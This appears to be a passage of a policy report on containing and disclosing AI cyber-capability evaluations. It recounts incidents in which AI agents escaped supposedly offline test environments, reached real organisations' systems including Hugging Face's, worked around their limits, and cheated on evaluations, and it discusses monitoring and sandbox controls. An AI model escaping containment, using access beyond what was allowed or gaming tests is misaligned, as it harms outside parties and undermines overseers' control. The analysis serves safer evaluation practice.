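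This required little skill. OpenAI, whose models were involved, describes the website's weakness as basic. The instructions probably made matters worse, because a model operating as if it were offline has no reason to treat any website as real. Evaluators can check a network connection before each run far more easily than they can predict how a model will use one.

Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards and promised a white paper on running such tests safely. The affected parties were told. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, the investigation had found no effect beyond the website's own data. Other developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same environment. Siddik describes a similar disclosure by Anthropic, whose models reached real organisations' systems three times from a third party's test environment that was supposed to be an offline simulation.

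### AISI's pause and its new controls

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work after a first phase of security improvements, made with the NCSC's support.

AISI had promised three changes. The first was finer control over internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation rather than allow by default. AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Finally, it reviewed how it designs tests and added checks that the instructions are correct and that an agent can complete the task by the intended route.

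These measures closely address AISI's own failures. The check for impossible tasks might also have helped OpenAI, whose agents began working around their limits when they could not get the files they needed. None of the measures guarantees containment, and OpenAI's experience in June showed that live monitoring works only if someone acts on the alerts.

By November AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without internet access, giving up some realism. It still disabled the model's cyber safeguards so that it could measure the model's full ability.

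### What is lost without the internet?

Real attackers can download tools, read about newly discovered flaws, rent servers and deceive people. An agent without internet access can do none of this unless the evaluators provide substitutes. A failure in a closed environment is therefore weaker evidence that the model would fail in real use, and even a success may understate how quickly or cheaply the model could attack.

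Internet access can make a score more accurate, but it also lets an agent look up answers. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A higher score with the internet on could reflect better tools, a copied solution, or both, and evaluators would have to read the run records to tell which.

Researchers can restore some realism inside the sandbox by replacing ordinary downloads with a local library of tools and documents, and by simulating companies or software projects so that they can study attacks on suppliers without involving a real maintainer. These substitutes take work to build, leave out whatever the designers did not think of, and may be easy to recognise as artificial. Any service that fetches material from outside the sandbox is also a possible way out of it, as OpenAI's package service was.

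A closed sandbox can also reveal more than its designers expect. In April, AISI described an agent that identified AISI by name from inside a sandbox, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent did this even though AISI had initially tried to hide such information.

CSIS's guide argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and, after the recent failures, should not try. That is a reasonable rule for routine testing. But criminals using an open-weight model will have the internet access that these tests leave out, so some abilities may first show up in real attacks. For the few questions that need outside access, evaluators could allow connections only to named services whose owners have agreed, with a person watching and able to stop the run.

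### How much should evaluators publish?

Containment also matters after a test ends, because the records may be dangerous. A transcript, the full record of an agent's messages and commands, may contain a working exploit, whereas a set of tasks based on flaws that developers have already fixed gives attackers fairly little information. Yet outsiders often need the transcript to judge a result. AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces a tool for reading these records, points out that a final score reveals little about which approaches an agent tried, where it got stuck or how the test's design affected it.

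Public benchmarks are the easiest to check because anyone can run the same tasks, look for grading mistakes and test a new model without asking permission. Their main weakness is contamination. They are also hard to compare with one another because, as Siddik notes, they use different tasks, supporting software and definitions of success. They are best suited to research on methods, where independent repetition matters more than an up-to-date estimate of danger.

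Private test suites, such as Irregular's, are less exposed to contamination, so they are better suited to repeated comparisons of new models. But outsiders have to take them on trust, and Irregular's error shows that a specialist company can be wrong about its own set-up. Private answers are also only as secure as the computers that store them. For example, OpenAI's agents sought solutions in Hugging Face's internal systems.

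The argument for classified tests, like the one the US government is developing, is that they can use secret knowledge. In 2024, AISI described this knowledge as a unique strength of state-backed evaluators. For example, a government might know how a hostile state attacks power stations, but publishing a realistic test of this would help other attackers. This is a strong reason to keep the tasks secret, but a weaker reason to hide the number of runs, the computing budget or the error rate, which would usually reveal much less.

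A summary-only report gives conclusions and perhaps a few scores. An organisation can publish one quickly to warn the public while software makers are still fixing the flaws involved, and it protects people named in the records. But the organisation also chooses what to leave out. The first accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion had this limitation, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share more of what it had learned.

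OpenAI later published a detailed technical report on the intrusion. Defenders can use it to check their own systems, and other laboratories can see which warnings OpenAI missed. It also gives attackers more to study than AISI's public summary did. Withholding the most sensitive details until owners have installed the fixes would reduce that risk, but machines that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

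A proposed US law may not require even a summary. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. However, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the bill's draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure of the breach and that its reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Depending on how courts read that phrase, developers might not have to report the kind of incident the bill's sponsors cited.

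Evaluators can publish a test's rules, number of runs, budgets and known faults, while giving full transcripts to reviewers who agree to keep dangerous details private. They can also release old tasks once the flaws are fixed and the tests no longer distinguish between the best models. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would no longer depend only on the organisation that ran the test. The reviewers need time and expertise as well as access. Tools such as Transect use language models to sort and interpret long transcripts, but AISI warns that these automated judgements can be wrong. Someone has to check them against the original transcripts.
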